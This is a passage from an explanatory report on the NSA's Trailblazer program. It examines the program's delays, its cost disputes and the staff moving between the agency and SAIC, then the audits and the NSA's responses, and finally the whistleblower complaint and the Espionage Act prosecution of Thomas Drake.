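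UPI quoted the joint congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks, which warned that full implementation of Trailblazer might be five years away and that "confusion still exists at NSA" over what the program would provide. Agency staff overseeing a contractor will have trouble telling it that it has delivered the wrong thing if they do not know what they are buying.

### Milestone B moves

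SAIC's 26-month demonstration period ran from September 2002 to November 2004. The demonstration was supposed to finish just in time to inform Milestone B, the decision on full development, which the NSA had scheduled for December 2004.

The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General reported that the NSA had postponed the decision because of technical issues with the demonstration platform, and that the program would be ready in February 2005 at the earliest. No further detail survives in the public copy of the report, so it isn't clear whether the problem was in the framework, the security features or something else.

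The auditors had recommended an outside assessment to inform the Milestone B decision. In August 2004, NSA managers said they were setting up an independent review team and intended it to finish in time for the decision, because its work would affect cost and schedule. The review had not begun when the final audit came out on December 15, and the auditors asked the NSA how it would remove the risk of a late assessment.

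The NSA's answer is in two memoranda attached to the released audit. The first, dated February 8, 2005, came from the office responsible for the NSA's large programs. It reported that an advisory panel chartered by the director had recommended that Trailblazer be "rebaselined", and that Milestone B would now come late in the fourth quarter of fiscal year 2005, around September. The second, dated February 11 and signed by Maria O'Connor, the NSA's chief of staff, gave the auditors the new date and said there was now enough time for the assessment.

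Rebaselining a program means replacing its approved plan for cost, schedule and scope with a new one. This can be the honest thing to do when everybody knows the old plan is impossible, because reporting against it each month wastes effort. But rebaselining also makes the program look healthier than it is, because managers measure later delays from the new dates. Someone who read only the reports after February 2005 might conclude that Trailblazer was on time.

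The February 8 memorandum also advised against a formal plan to reduce the risk of a late assessment. Its reasons were that the office was committed to the work, the team was forming, the first meeting would be in March, and the reviewers would report by May 31. The office called the risk to the programs' cost and schedule "very low". It was probably right, but mainly because the decision the assessment was meant to inform had been delayed by about nine months.

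When the memoranda were written, Trailblazer had not yet reached Milestone B, and the NSA had not approved full development. The program was almost five years old, and the original term of SAIC's contract had run out.

### What it cost

Several sums are cited as the cost of Trailblazer. They measure different things, and the official figures that could show how they relate are secret.

| Amount | What it covers | Where it comes from |
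|---|---|---|
| $10 million and $50 million | Contracts in 2001 to help define the program | UPI, from public records |
| $280 million | The demonstration platform, over 26 months | SAIC's announcement |
| "A couple to several hundred million" dollars | The amount by which the NSA underestimated costs | Hayden's Senate testimony, April 2005 |
| More than $1 billion | The program as a whole | The Baltimore Sun and later press accounts |
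| Blacked out | The estimated development cost, and the cost of the demonstration effort | The Defense Department's auditors |

Hayden gave his figure on April 14, 2005, at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on his promotion to principal deputy director of national intelligence. His figure is the best evidence of an overrun, because he had no reason to exaggerate it. But he did not give the original budget, so nobody can calculate the overrun as a percentage.

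UPI added an overrun of $200 million to $300 million to the $280 million contract and concluded that Trailblazer might already be costing twice what the government had expected. UPI's addition was correct, but it treated the contract for the demonstration as the budget for the whole program. If the NSA had expected to spend $800 million on the whole program, a $300 million overrun would be serious but would not come close to doubling the cost. UPI did write "may", and it reported that neither the NSA nor the committee would disclose the overrun, the total budget or the planned completion date.

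The press totals above $1 billion are also hard to check. On UPI's reading, the SAIC contract and its overrun come to at most $580 million, and the small contracts of 2001 are far too small to make up the difference. The rest could be other Trailblazer contracts, NSA staff costs, or money spent after April 2005. Some press accounts put the eventual value of the SAIC contract alone at $1.2 billion, which would explain the total if it is right. A total above $1 billion is believable, but it rests on press reports rather than a published account of the spending.

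Another exchange at the same hearing suggests why the overrun was possible. Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, said that agencies routinely underestimated the price of major systems, and that Congress now required an independent cost estimate for any intelligence program above $500 million. Estimates existed for 16 programs, and the president's budget fully funded only 12. Hayden replied that the NSA had "personal experience with this" on some major programs, where its own estimates had differed from the independent ones. He did not name the programs or say whether the NSA's estimates were higher or lower, but Roberts had asked about underestimates, so he probably meant that they were lower.

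Representative John Murtha, who had come to introduce Hayden, told the same hearing that he had never seen a better manager and that Hayden had modernized the NSA within the money it was given. The claim about money can be true even though Trailblazer ran hundreds of millions of dollars over budget. An agency with a fixed total can pay for one program's overrun by cutting or delaying others, so a legislator who watches only the total will not see the overrun.

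### SAIC and the NSA

In January 2006, the Baltimore Sun described how often senior people had moved between the NSA and SAIC. William Black retired from the NSA's top ranks in 1997 and became an assistant vice president at SAIC. Hayden brought him back in 2000 as the NSA's deputy director. By 2002, Black was overseeing Trailblazer, and SAIC was its prime contractor.

Hal Smith and Sam Visner, two senior NSA managers who had worked on Trailblazer, went in the opposite direction and took jobs at SAIC. A former senior intelligence official, speaking anonymously, said Smith then worked on Trailblazer for the company. SAIC had also hired Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, into its management. According to the Sun, people in the intelligence agencies called the company "NSA West".

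These moves meant that the official in charge of judging SAIC's work had been one of its executives a few years earlier, and that NSA managers on the program could reasonably see SAIC as a possible future employer. Even without a bribe, a manager who may want a job at a company next year has a reason to describe its late delivery as a technical difficulty instead of a failure, and may do so without noticing.

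These facts do not show that Black or anyone else steered the contract to SAIC. He returned to the NSA after Hayden had signed the charter, and SAIC first joined the program as part of a team led by another company. Much of the movement of staff between the agency and its contractors also has an innocent explanation. Very few people understood signals intelligence and held the necessary clearances, and most of them had learned the work at the NSA. Companies that wanted to build systems for the agency had to hire its former staff, and the agency had to hire people back because it had stopped recruiting. Settling the question of favoritism would require the evaluators' scores, the losing bids, and knowledge of whether Black recused himself from the decision.

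Critics can also point to Smith's other project at SAIC. The same former official said Smith had worked on Virtual Case File, a $170 million system that the FBI abandoned in 2005. Two failures in two years look bad for the company, but they could equally mean that agencies tended to hire SAIC when they had a large computer problem and no clear idea of the solution. Either way, the NSA did not get one supposed benefit of its close relationship with SAIC, a contractor that understood the agency well enough to deliver what it needed.

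### The cancellation and Hayden's explanation

Lieutenant General Keith Alexander succeeded Hayden at the NSA in 2005. In 2006 the agency abandoned Trailblazer, three years before it was due to begin operating, and moved to a set of smaller programs called Turbulence. The Sun reported in May 2006 that Alexander had forced Black out as deputy director, and a successor took over that August. The NSA offered Black a post as its liaison in London. These events suggest dissatisfaction with the old leadership's management, but they do not prove that Trailblazer was the reason.

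Hayden had begun to explain the failure a year before the cancellation. In the testimony that UPI reported, he said the work was far harder than anyone had expected, and that the delays were even "more dramatic" than the costs. He said companies had responded remarkably well when the NSA asked for something they already had, or nearly had, but were no better than the NSA at inventing something that didn't yet exist. He repeats that judgment in his memoir.

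He told the senators that one lesson for the NSA was to avoid "moon shots" and improve gradually instead, through spiral development. The other was to work much more closely with its contractors, because there was a middle ground between doing everything in-house and "just exporting the problem".

Most of what Hayden said is persuasive, and it was hard for him to say, since he had spent years moving work to industry. But it fits awkwardly with the NSA's announcement that it had hired SAIC, which promised that the company would integrate commercial technologies already "proven to be scalable, agile, robust, secure, and interoperable". If the technologies were proven, the contractors should have been doing the kind of work at which Hayden found them remarkable. The most likely explanation is that the individual products existed but nobody had joined them into a system that could do the NSA's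 work at the NSA's scale. In that case, the agency had mistaken a research problem for a purchasing problem, and the companies that bid for the contract had little reason to correct it.

The auditors had already described Trailblazer as a series of spiral developments in December 2004, four months before Hayden recommended the method to the Senate as a remedy. Either the program used spiral development in name only, or it used the method and failed anyway.

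Hayden gave a different defense in his memoir. *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11*, a Just Security article critical of him, quotes him calling Trailblazer "more a venture capital fund than a single program", with investments in a variety of initiatives. He conceded that people had maligned it "not altogether unfairly".

The comparison with a venture fund does not fit Trailblazer's largest known contract, which put $280 million into a single team. A venture fund backs many small companies and stops paying for those that do badly. It expects most to fail and hopes that one or two will pay for the rest, so counting its failures is not a fair way to judge it. Hayden had also presented the platform in his 2002 message as a step toward a "complete, integrated" signals intelligence capability. In making the comparison, he may have been thinking of smaller projects that the program also paid for,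 but the NSA has kept secret which of them succeeded.

The critics' explanation is simpler. The four complainants alleged that Trailblazer wasted money and that the NSA had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs, by which they mainly meant ThinThread. On their account, they had already invented much of what the agency needed. OODA Loop's *Mid Hearing Assessment of Hayden Confirmation*, a blog post written during Hayden's hearing to become director of the CIA in May 2006, called Trailblazer an "abject failure" by all public accounts. The post also noted an apparent discrepancy between what Hayden had said about the program the year before and what he remembered saying, though it credited him with giving the right answer this time.

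Hayden and the complainants agree that the NSA handed too much of the problem to industry, but they disagree about whether he could have known this earlier. Hayden said the work was harder than anyone anticipated, but "anyone" is hard to accept in full. An outside review had criticized the program's execution and expense in July 2001, fourteen months before the SAIC award, and the agency's own engineers had been arguing for a smaller approach since before the charter. Hayden could fairly reply that reviewers complain about most large programs and that the engineers were promoting their own system. This explains why he discounted the warnings, but it doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen the trouble.

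### What the NSA said it got

The NSA never accepted that the money had bought nothing, and in its August 2004 comments on the draft audit it said that Trailblazer had already delivered significant capabilities while still in development. The auditors also wrote in their summary of results that the NSA had enhanced its existing systems for exploiting digital networks. The surrounding words are blacked out, so it is unclear whether the auditors were crediting Trailblazer or other projects.

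Mary Payne, an NSA spokeswoman, told UPI in April 2005 that intelligence agencies and the Defense Department had successfully used several Trailblazer technologies and products since September 11. She said she could not discuss specifics. The NSA was restructuring the contract to get the useful components into service faster, she added, but she would not say how much this would cost or whether it would delay the rest.

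A program of this size probably produced something that worked. Contractors write a lot of software in several years, and some of it usually outlives the system they wrote it for, as parts of ThinThread did. But the NSA had set out to buy an integrated system, and by 2005 it was defending a collection of parts. Only people with access to the classified record can say how good the parts were, how many people used them and whether the agency could have bought them for a fraction of the price.

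## The reviews and audits: what they found and what the NSA did with them

A few people examined the classified record while Trailblazer was running, and most of those whose views have become public were critical. The NSA has blacked out much of what they wrote, but the rest shows when they gave warnings and how the agency responded.

### Roark's questions and Hayden's memorandum

Diane Roark, the House intelligence committee staff member who had helped fund ThinThread, questioned why the NSA was starting a much larger program for similar work. Committee staff can't order an agency to do anything, but they can ask for briefings and advise members on the budget. To do either well, they need to hear from people who disagree with the agency's managers, as Roark did from the ThinThread team.

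In April 2000, within weeks of signing Trailblazer's charter, Hayden sent a memorandum to the whole workforce complaining that staff had opposed the agency's position in a session with its congressional overseers. He wrote "I cannot tolerate them" about actions contrary to the agency's decisions.

The director had a reasonable point about discipline, because he couldn't run an agency in which every team that lost an argument took it to Congress. But the people who had lost this argument were well placed to explain what might be wrong with the decision. If staff may tell overseers only what the agency has agreed, the overseers learn what the director has decided but very little about whether he is right. The memorandum didn't stop the ThinThread team from complaining, and nobody has shown that it silenced anyone else in particular, but the whole workforce could see from it what the director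 thought of people who took such complaints to Congress.

### The studies of 2001

The House intelligence committee then ordered an outside study of the NSA's modernization. The public record doesn't show whether this was Roark's idea. The National Center for Applied Technology, part of the National Technology Alliance, did the study. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, the study team reviewed the work under way in Trailblazer's program office, interviewed key staff, and reported on July 13, 2001.

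The team observed that Trailblazer "was poorly executed and had an overly expensive" something, but the NSA has blacked out the noun. Later accounts usually say that the program was too expensive. The team may have meant that, but an overly expensive management office would be a much smaller fault than an overly expensive design.

The NSA also withheld the study's recommendations, even though the auditors had marked at least part of the list unclassified. As a result, the public can't read some of the advice Congress asked for in 2001.

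Little more than a month after the study, NSA managers ended ThinThread's development in favor of Trailblazer, which the team had just criticized. The decision looks bad, but the team may have recommended repairing Trailblazer rather than replacing it. The auditors cited the study again in an appendix that begins with a technical review of ThinThread, so the study may have had some bearing on the choice between the two systems, though the readable text doesn't show what it was.

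After the study, the chief of the NSA's signals intelligence programs invited the same team back for a "quick-look" review, which it completed in December 2001. The team noticed changes in the NSA's management and in its plan for acquiring Trailblazer, and thought these were a promising response to the earlier problems. The NSA has blacked out the review's new findings too, but they were presumably unfavorable, because the auditors introduced them with the word "despite".

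One of the changes may have been the decision to pay for a demonstration in 2002 instead of moving toward production. If the study team's criticism led to that decision, it was useful, but the public record doesn't establish the connection.

NSA staff did their own technical reviews in fiscal year 2001. A "tiger team" (specialists assembled to work on one problem) also made a recommendation. The agency has blacked out so much of these reviews that outsiders can't tell whether they supported the critics or the program's managers.

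Congress also criticized the NSA in the defense authorization for fiscal year 2002, which became law in December 2001. In a passage reproduced by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, Congress credited the agency with "great strides" in transforming itself in many areas. But the NSA had apparently made "only modest progress in the area most important to its future", the technical ability to work against a target that is redacted in the released text. The auditors placed the passage under a heading about digital networks, so the target was almost certainly the global network that Trailblazer was meant to exploit.

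The passage is marked top secret, so it probably came from a classified annex to the legislation rather than the public law. If so, voters and most engineers could not read Congress's complaint. The readable part contains no order to stop or change Trailblazer. Nine months later, the NSA awarded SAIC the $280 million demonstration contract.

### The NSA inspector general and the hired engineers

The NSA's own inspector general also reported on the program. According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, that report discussed contract cost increases that had no proper basis, excessive labor rates for contractor staff, and faults in how the agency managed the statement of work, which sets out what a contractor has to do.

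This report's title refers to a "Systems Engineering and Technical Assistance Contract", though people who mention the report often assume that it dealt with the main Trailblazer contract. Agencies use such contracts to hire outside engineers who help them plan programs and check what other companies deliver. The NSA was short of engineers and had hired some to help manage the work, and its inspector general found that it was paying too much for them. The public summary doesn't say how much the agency overpaid or whether it recovered any of the money.

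Press accounts date the report to 2003, but the auditors' date of September 30, 2004 is more likely correct for the finished report. The "03" in the report's number, ST-03-0014, probably marks the year the inspector general opened the review, and a reporter could easily have taken it for the year of publication. The auditors might have made a mistake, since they put the wrong year, 2005, on the summary page of their own report. But they listed a full date, and an inquiry opened in 2003 could well have lasted until the following September.

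The report came two years after the NSA hired SAIC and only eleven weeks before the Defense Department's auditors published their own results, so it was less of an early warning than it seems in the press accounts.

### The hotline complaint

In September 2002, Binney, Loomis, Wiebe and Roark complained to the Defense Department's inspector general in a letter to the Defense Hotline. They accused the NSA of fraud, waste and abuse, and asked the inspector general to audit and investigate how the agency had acquired Trailblazer and ThinThread.

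The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General reduced the letter to four allegations. The complainants alleged that Trailblazer's development had wasted money, but the NSA has blacked out the amount. They also alleged that the agency had disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs and had modified or suppressed studies. The remaining allegation seems to concern something the NSA failed to do, but the agency has blacked out nearly all of it.

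These charges need different kinds of evidence. An auditor can look for waste in contracts and budgets. Showing that managers disregarded a solution requires evidence that they knew about it and that it would have worked. Proving that they suppressed a study requires an earlier version of it, or a witness who saw what they removed. Fraud generally requires proof of deliberate deception, and the audit's two published findings include no such accusation.

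### How the auditors worked

The audit ran from April 2003, seven months after the complaint, to May 2004. The auditors read documents dated from November 2000 to October 2003, including mission requirements, descriptions of how the systems would operate, contracts and budgets. They interviewed NSA and contractor staff, and the inspector general's technical specialists helped them analyze the acquisition.

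The auditors examined only the allegations about how the NSA acquired Trailblazer and ThinThread. They did not review the agency's management controls, the routine checks meant to catch problems across an organization, so the audit could find that the NSA was buying the wrong system without explaining why the agency's procedures had allowed it. They also did not examine whether the NSA was using parts of ThinThread lawfully.

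Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked not to be named because they feared reprisal from management. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General told the NSA that a single paragraph of the report often combined information from several people. After managers challenged the draft, the auditors went back to their sources and adjusted some of the wording.

Anonymity protected the witnesses but made the report harder to judge. A reader can't tell whether a criticism came from three engineers in different offices or from one person who had worked on ThinThread and resented its cancellation. NSA managers could dispute a claim but couldn't show that the person making it had been in no position to know. The witnesses' fear of being identified is also evidence about the agency, because they were speaking to federal auditors who had a legal right to the information. Federal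 agents later investigated several of the complainants, so the witnesses had reason to be careful.

### The two findings

In June 2011, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight obtained the inspector general's audit and quoted two of its findings in *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste*. The auditors concluded that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources to develop a digital network exploitation system" and that this system could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available to the agency's analysts.

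The other finding, on Trailblazer and the NSA's wider transformation, was more cautious. The auditors wrote that the agency "may be developing a less capable long-term digital network exploitation solution" that would also take longer and cost significantly more to develop.

"Less capable", "longer" and "more" imply a comparison, but the quoted sentence does not name the alternative. The auditors may have been comparing Trailblazer with ThinThread, the obvious candidate given the complaint, or with some combination of Trailblazer and ThinThread, since their appendix had a section on an "optimal system". Without the missing pages, the finding can't be taken as proof that ThinThread was the better system.

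The word "may" was appropriate in 2004, when SAIC had not finished the demonstration and nobody could know how the complete system would perform. Hayden admitted to delays and a cost overrun the following April, which supports the warning about time and cost. The question of capability remains unsettled because the NSA never completed the system.

### What the auditors asked for

The auditors sent the NSA a draft in June 2004, and the agency replied in August. The auditors made six recommendations, three under each finding. The NSA has redacted the substance of the three recommendations under the finding about inefficiency, so the table shows only the agency's responses to them.

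| Recommendation | What is still readable | The NSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 | Almost nothing | Refused |
| A.2 | Almost nothing; the auditors reworded it when managers said they did not understand part of it | Refused |
| A.3 | Almost nothing | Partly agreed |
| B.1 | Appoint a team to assess the demonstration platform | Partly agreed, pending a study of the effect on cost and schedule |
| B.2 | Give the results to the official deciding on Milestone B | Agreed, once the team had finished |
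| B.3 | Very little, but it relied on the same assessment | Agreed, on the same condition |

In their covering letter, the auditors counted the last two answers as only partial agreement. This seems right, because an agency that agrees to pass on the results of an assessment has promised little until the assessment exists. They also noted that most of the partial agreements depended on Trailblazer's managers and the executive above them, who would wait for estimates from the review team before deciding whether to agree in full. The people running the program therefore had a large say in how far the NSA accepted criticism of it.

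The auditors called the NSA's immediate steps to set up an independent review team "commendable" and said that the agency's proposed actions met the intent of their recommendation. But the team was slow to start, and it had enough time only because the NSA postponed Milestone B.

The recommendation to assess the platform was modest. The auditors wanted people outside the program to examine the demonstration before an official approved a much larger commitment. In the public part of their report, they didn't ask the NSA to cancel Trailblazer or revive ThinThread. Even a confident manager should have wanted the outside examination, because a good result would have answered the critics.

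### The NSA's defense

NSA managers told the auditors that the draft left out significant information and contained wrong or misleading statements. They said the auditors had documented no evidence to support the hotline complaint, and they expected the independent assessment to confirm the agency's position. They also wanted the report to emphasize the agency's cooperation and its responsiveness to Congress.

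According to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, the NSA's director stated that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. This claim deserves some respect, because the NSA probably employed more people who understood signals intelligence than any other organization in the country. But many of these people worked for the managers whose decisions the auditors were questioning. Binney and his colleagues were also veteran NSA experts, and they had reached the opposite conclusion.

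Building such a system also takes more than cryptology, and a skilled codebreaker may have no special knowledge of whether a contractor can combine dozens of commercial products on schedule. The 2001 study team had criticized how the NSA was carrying out the program, and a general statement of confidence from cryptologists does little to answer that criticism.

The managers used the July 2001 study selectively. To rebut the allegation of waste, they cited its observation that Trailblazer had wider aims than exploiting digital networks. But the same team had called the program poorly executed, which its wider aims don't excuse.

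### Allegations that became findings

Near the start of their report, the auditors summarized the hotline complaint as background, including its claims that Trailblazer "wasted" a large sum of money and that the NSA "disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs". Later accounts often present these claims as the inspector general's own conclusions. NSA managers also read them as the auditors' own statements and objected to both.

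The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General told the managers that they had misread the summary's reference to wasted money. It stated that it "does not claim" that Trailblazer wasted the money, and that the phrase only described an allegation. The audit therefore did not find that a particular sum was wasted, though it can fairly be cited for inefficiency, which is close to waste in the everyday sense. The Project On Government Oversight headline about "allegations of waste" is defensible if it refers to this inefficiency, but not if readers take it to mean that the auditors had confirmed an amount.

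When the NSA denied the charge about disregarded solutions, the auditors replied that its comments were inaccurate and that the report dealt with the major issues the managers had raised. They did not repeat their earlier answer that they were only relaying the complaint. The NSA has blacked out the rest of their explanation. The auditors defended the charge, but it is still an allegation and not one of the two formal findings.

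The allegation about modified or suppressed studies has received less attention, though the auditors gave it stronger support. When managers questioned it, the auditors replied that they had "documented information to support this statement" but had promised to keep the sources anonymous. The text around this exchange is redacted, so outside readers cannot tell which studies the auditors meant or what managers had changed. The auditors may have meant the 2001 reviews, but no unredacted passage confirms this.

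If this allegation is right, it may be the most serious of the three. Congress can commission an excellent study and still make a bad decision if managers alter the result before Congress reads it. A public report would be much harder to alter unnoticed, because the people who wrote it could object publicly. People who write a classified study can complain only to others with clearances, and in this case their complaint would have been about the agency that employed them or controlled their access.

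### Who read the audit

The auditors numbered 50 copies of the final report. Their distribution list includes four senior offices in the Pentagon, the NSA's director, and the inspectors general of the NSA and three other defense intelligence agencies. It also includes the chairman and senior minority member of each of the intelligence and armed services committees in both houses of Congress, and of the two subcommittees that approve defense spending.

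So at most twelve legislators were on the list, but they were well placed to change the program because they could question Hayden in closed session or cut his budget. The public record doesn't show whether the audit led any of them to do either.

The GAO, the audit agency of Congress, was not on the list. The auditors had followed the government auditing standards that the GAO publishes. They also noted that their work covered two areas the GAO had designated high-risk in the Defense Department, inefficient infrastructure and investments in information technology. But the GAO generally did not review intelligence programs unless an intelligence committee asked.

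A GAO audit could have compared Trailblazer with failed computer projects in other departments, including the FBI's Virtual Case File, though it might not have found out more about the program's engineering. The GAO also usually publishes its findings. Even a short unclassified summary in 2003, reporting that the program was late and had no settled purpose, would have let legislators outside the intelligence committees ask about it.

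The public waited six and a half years to see any of the Defense Department's audit. The Project On Government Oversight obtained a heavily redacted copy through a freedom of information request in 2011, about five years after the NSA abandoned Trailblazer. The inspector general's website still lists the report as classified but offers an unclassified version. The full report is marked classified until November 2029.

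In September 2013, John Greenewald, who runs an online archive of government documents called The Black Vault, requested all records of the Trailblazer investigation. In March 2016, the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General sent him one document, another redacted copy of the same audit. It has the same NSA document number as the copy already in circulation and contains nothing new of substance.

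### Where the scrutiny failed

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2000 | Hayden rebukes staff who told Congress that they disagreed with the agency |
| July 2001 | An outside team reports to Congress that Trailblazer is poorly executed |
| August 2001 | The NSA ends ThinThread's development |
| December 2001 | The outside team completes its follow-up, and Congress criticizes the NSA's progress |
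| September 2002 | The NSA hires SAIC, and the four complainants write to the hotline |
| April 2003 | The Defense Department's auditors begin work |
| June 2004 | They send the NSA a draft |
| September 2004 | The NSA's inspector general reports on the technical assistance contract |
| December 2004 | The Defense Department's auditors issue their final report |
| February 2005 | The NSA tells the auditors that it has postponed Milestone B |
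| 2006 | The NSA abandons Trailblazer |

About five years passed between the first outside study and the cancellation. The Defense Department's audit alone took 27 months from complaint to final report, slightly longer than SAIC was supposed to take for the whole demonstration. An agency can still learn what went wrong from an audit that slow, but the audit is much less likely to save the money.

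The reviewers mostly had the access they needed. The 2001 team interviewed Trailblazer's staff, and the auditors read top-secret documents. Hayden's memorandum and the witnesses' fear of reprisal probably kept some information from the reviewers, but they still learned enough to identify poor execution in the program's second year.

Expertise was a harder problem. The inspector general had technical specialists, and the 2001 team's job was to judge technology. But when the NSA replied that the best experts in the world supported its approach, legislators had no easy way to decide who was right. They couldn't send the review and the reply to a university engineer or a retired telephone executive for an opinion, and another classified review would take months.

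Several of the reviewers also lacked independence. The director could remove the NSA's inspector general, the head of signals intelligence programs commissioned the follow-up study, and the NSA's own program executives were choosing the team that would assess the demonstration platform. This gave managers more control over when reviews happened and which questions they covered, although the follow-up study and the inspector general's report on labor rates were still critical.

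The reviews' greatest weakness was that none of the reviewers could stop Trailblazer or make the NSA adopt a recommendation. The auditors tried to solve this by tying their main request to Milestone B, when an official could refuse to approve full development. But each delay in the demonstration also delayed that decision, and the NSA kept spending money on the demonstration in the meantime. A milestone is a much less effective check when a program takes years to reach it.

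Congress could have withheld money without waiting for a milestone. The intelligence committees may have pressed the agency privately, and some members probably did not want to cut a program for finding terrorists so soon after September 11. They also had a reasonable argument for patience, because very few programs would be finished if Congress canceled every one that received a bad report. But by the end of 2001, the House committee's own study team had looked at Trailblazer twice, and the NSA had not yet signed the program's largest known contract. That was the least expensive time for Congress to insist on a small working system before paying for a large one.

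## The whistleblowers and the prosecution of Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA manager, was one of the witnesses who spoke to the Defense Department's auditors. He agreed with the four complainants that the agency had backed the wrong system. He had worked there as a contractor for about ten years before the agency hired him in August 2001, and he started on September 11. According to the Grand Jury for the District of Maryland's *Indictment* (2010), his duties were mainly to improve processes and efficiency, so his job included noticing waste but not telling a newspaper about it.

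### Superiors, Congress and the auditors

Drake's supporters say he took his concerns to his bosses, but the public record contains much more about what he told investigators. The fullest account is in a brief that the Government Accountability Project (2011) asked the court to consider on his behalf. The group, a nonprofit that defends whistleblowers, was on Drake's side and was representing him in a separate reprisal complaint.

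A House intelligence subcommittee subpoenaed Drake around December 2001 for its inquiry into counterterrorism before the September 11 attacks, and the joint congressional inquiry did the same the following summer. When Binney, Loomis, Wiebe and Roark wrote to the Defense Hotline in September 2002, they referred to him as a senior executive without naming him. He did not sign the letter. The four signers had retired by then, but Drake was still employed and could have lost his job.

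The auditors contacted Drake in 2003. He told his managers and the NSA inspector general's office, who instructed him to cooperate. Over about two years, he gave the auditors dozens of interviews, sent them several hundred e-mails and supplied at least 2,500 pages of documents by approved courier. Prosecutors did not dispute that the contact was extensive. In the Department of Justice's *Government’s Reply to Defendant’s Response to Motion in Limine to Preclude Evidence* (2011), they counted about 180 e-mails between Drake and the auditors that his lawyers might use as exhibits. One e-mail had 110 documents attached.

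Drake supplied much of the auditors' evidence, though they had other witnesses, and he helped to check an early draft of their report at their request. The Government Accountability Project argued that the audit vindicated him, but his involvement meant that it was not wholly independent confirmation of his views.

Prosecutors criticized Drake for not complaining to the NSA's own inspector general. No law required him to go there, and the NSA director, whose program Drake was criticizing, could remove the inspector general.

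According to the *Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* (Federal Public Defender, 2011), Drake also e-mailed the NSA's director about his concerns before he approached a reporter. Prosecutors argued that the audit left him no reason to go further, because if the auditors had agreed with him in 2004, he had done his duty. This argument is unpersuasive because the audit had not changed much. The NSA had refused some of the auditors' recommendations, and the report was secret.

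### Siobhan Gorman's articles

In November 2005, Roark asked Drake whether he would talk to Siobhan Gorman, who covered intelligence for the Baltimore Sun. The indictment calls the two women only "Person A" and "Reporter A", but journalists soon identified them. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Application to Unseal* (2017) cites several articles that named Gorman.

Drake wrote to Gorman under an alias through Hushmail, an encrypted e-mail service, and asked her to open an account there. Before telling her anything, he required that she never reveal his identity, never use him as her only source for a piece of information, and never tell him who her other sources were. They exchanged hundreds of e-mails and met no more than six times, and he commented on drafts of her articles. Washingtonian's *NSA Espionage Trial Could Avoid Calling Reporter to Stand* (2011) quoted a complaint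 that prosecutors had left out another of his conditions, that he would never give her classified information.

Gorman's articles of 2006 and 2007 described waste and mismanagement at the NSA. She reported that Trailblazer had cost more than a billion dollars and produced little, that managers had rejected ThinThread along with its privacy protections, and that the agency was running short of electricity at Fort Meade. She had sources other than Drake. Her article on ThinThread relied on four officials, and her article on the NSA's ties to SAIC came out before the period when prosecutors said he had helped her.

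Lucy Dalglish, who then led the Reporters Committee, told The New York Times that the articles had exposed "a multibillion-dollar boondoggle". No published accounting supports a figure that high, but the articles mattered to the public. Before they appeared, most of what people outside the government knew about the program's troubles came from a few sentences at open hearings.

Prosecutors alleged that some of the articles contained information about signals intelligence. Judge Richard Bennett found no evidence that Gorman had relied on any allegedly classified information found in Drake's house. This did not completely clear Drake. The lead prosecutor, William Welch, pointed out that Drake could have given Gorman secrets that she or her editors decided not to print, but Welch never charged him with doing so.

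### The searches of 2007

The FBI came to suspect Drake while investigating a different leak. On December 16, 2005, the New York Times revealed the NSA's warrantless surveillance under Stellar Wind. The FBI began looking for the newspaper's sources, and its suspects included the people who had complained about Trailblazer.

On July 26, 2007, agents searched the homes of Roark, Binney and Wiebe. Loomis says agents also searched his home that day, although some accounts leave him out. Binney says agents pointed guns at him and his wife. On November 28, agents searched Drake's home in Glenwood, Maryland, and the NSA suspended his security clearance. He resigned the following April to avoid dismissal.

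The government never charged any of the four complainants, and it never charged anyone with giving the Times the story. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, said publicly in 2008 that he had been one of the newspaper's sources. Jesselyn Radack of the Government Accountability Project, who represented Drake in his reprisal complaint, says Drake had no part in that leak.

Prosecutors at first considered a much broader case. According to Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration's War on Leaks*, an undated draft indictment alleged that Drake and the complainants had worked together to reveal secrets to Gorman. When the grand jury indicted Drake in April 2010, only one of the draft's four crimes remained, the willful retention of national defense information. Legal experts told the magazine that retention was easier to prove than conspiracy or disclosure, and the final charges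 seemed to reflect what prosecutors thought they could prove more than what they thought Drake had done wrong.

### The ten counts

| Counts | Charge | What the prosecutors alleged | Drake's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Willful retention of national defense information | He kept five classified documents at home | Two were not properly secret, and he had kept the other three by accident among papers for the audit |
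| 6 | Obstruction of justice | He shredded papers and deleted files from April 2006 to November 2007, knowing that the FBI was investigating leaks | He had not destroyed evidence |
| 7 to 10 | False statements | He lied to FBI agents about giving Gorman secrets, bringing classified documents home, copying text from them and taking classified notes | He denied lying |

The retention charges came under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law that covers much more than spying. The prosecutors had to prove that the documents related to the national defense, that Drake had no authority to keep them, and that he willfully kept them instead of returning them. They argued that they did not have to prove he meant to harm the country or even had reason to think he might. The law requires proof that a person had reason to think harm was possible when he passes on information from memory, but courts had held that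 it does not require this proof when the information is in a document.

On this reading, Drake's reasons were no defense. Welch argued that they helped the prosecution, because if Drake had taken documents home to reform the NSA, he had not taken them by mistake. So the more convincingly Drake's lawyers showed that he had gathered documents to expose waste, the more deliberate his possession of them would look.

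Drake's lawyers argued instead that the papers had ended up in his house by accident. He had handled thousands of pages for the auditors, and the lawyers said that the five charged documents were scattered through a "vast sea" of unclassified ones. They also said that he had shared more important documents with the auditors, and that he would have been expected to take those if he had been choosing secrets for a reporter. Welch replied that less important documents might have been easier to take out of the building. He also said that the government had not checked every paper from the house, so nobody could say that all the rest were unclassified.

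The Government Accountability Project argued that Drake would have had no classified documents at home if he had not been helping a federal audit. It did not claim that whistleblower law allowed him to keep such documents. Its argument is a strong reason for leniency and for doubting the government's choice of target, but a weaker defense to the charge itself, because the auditors had given him a secure way to send them documents.

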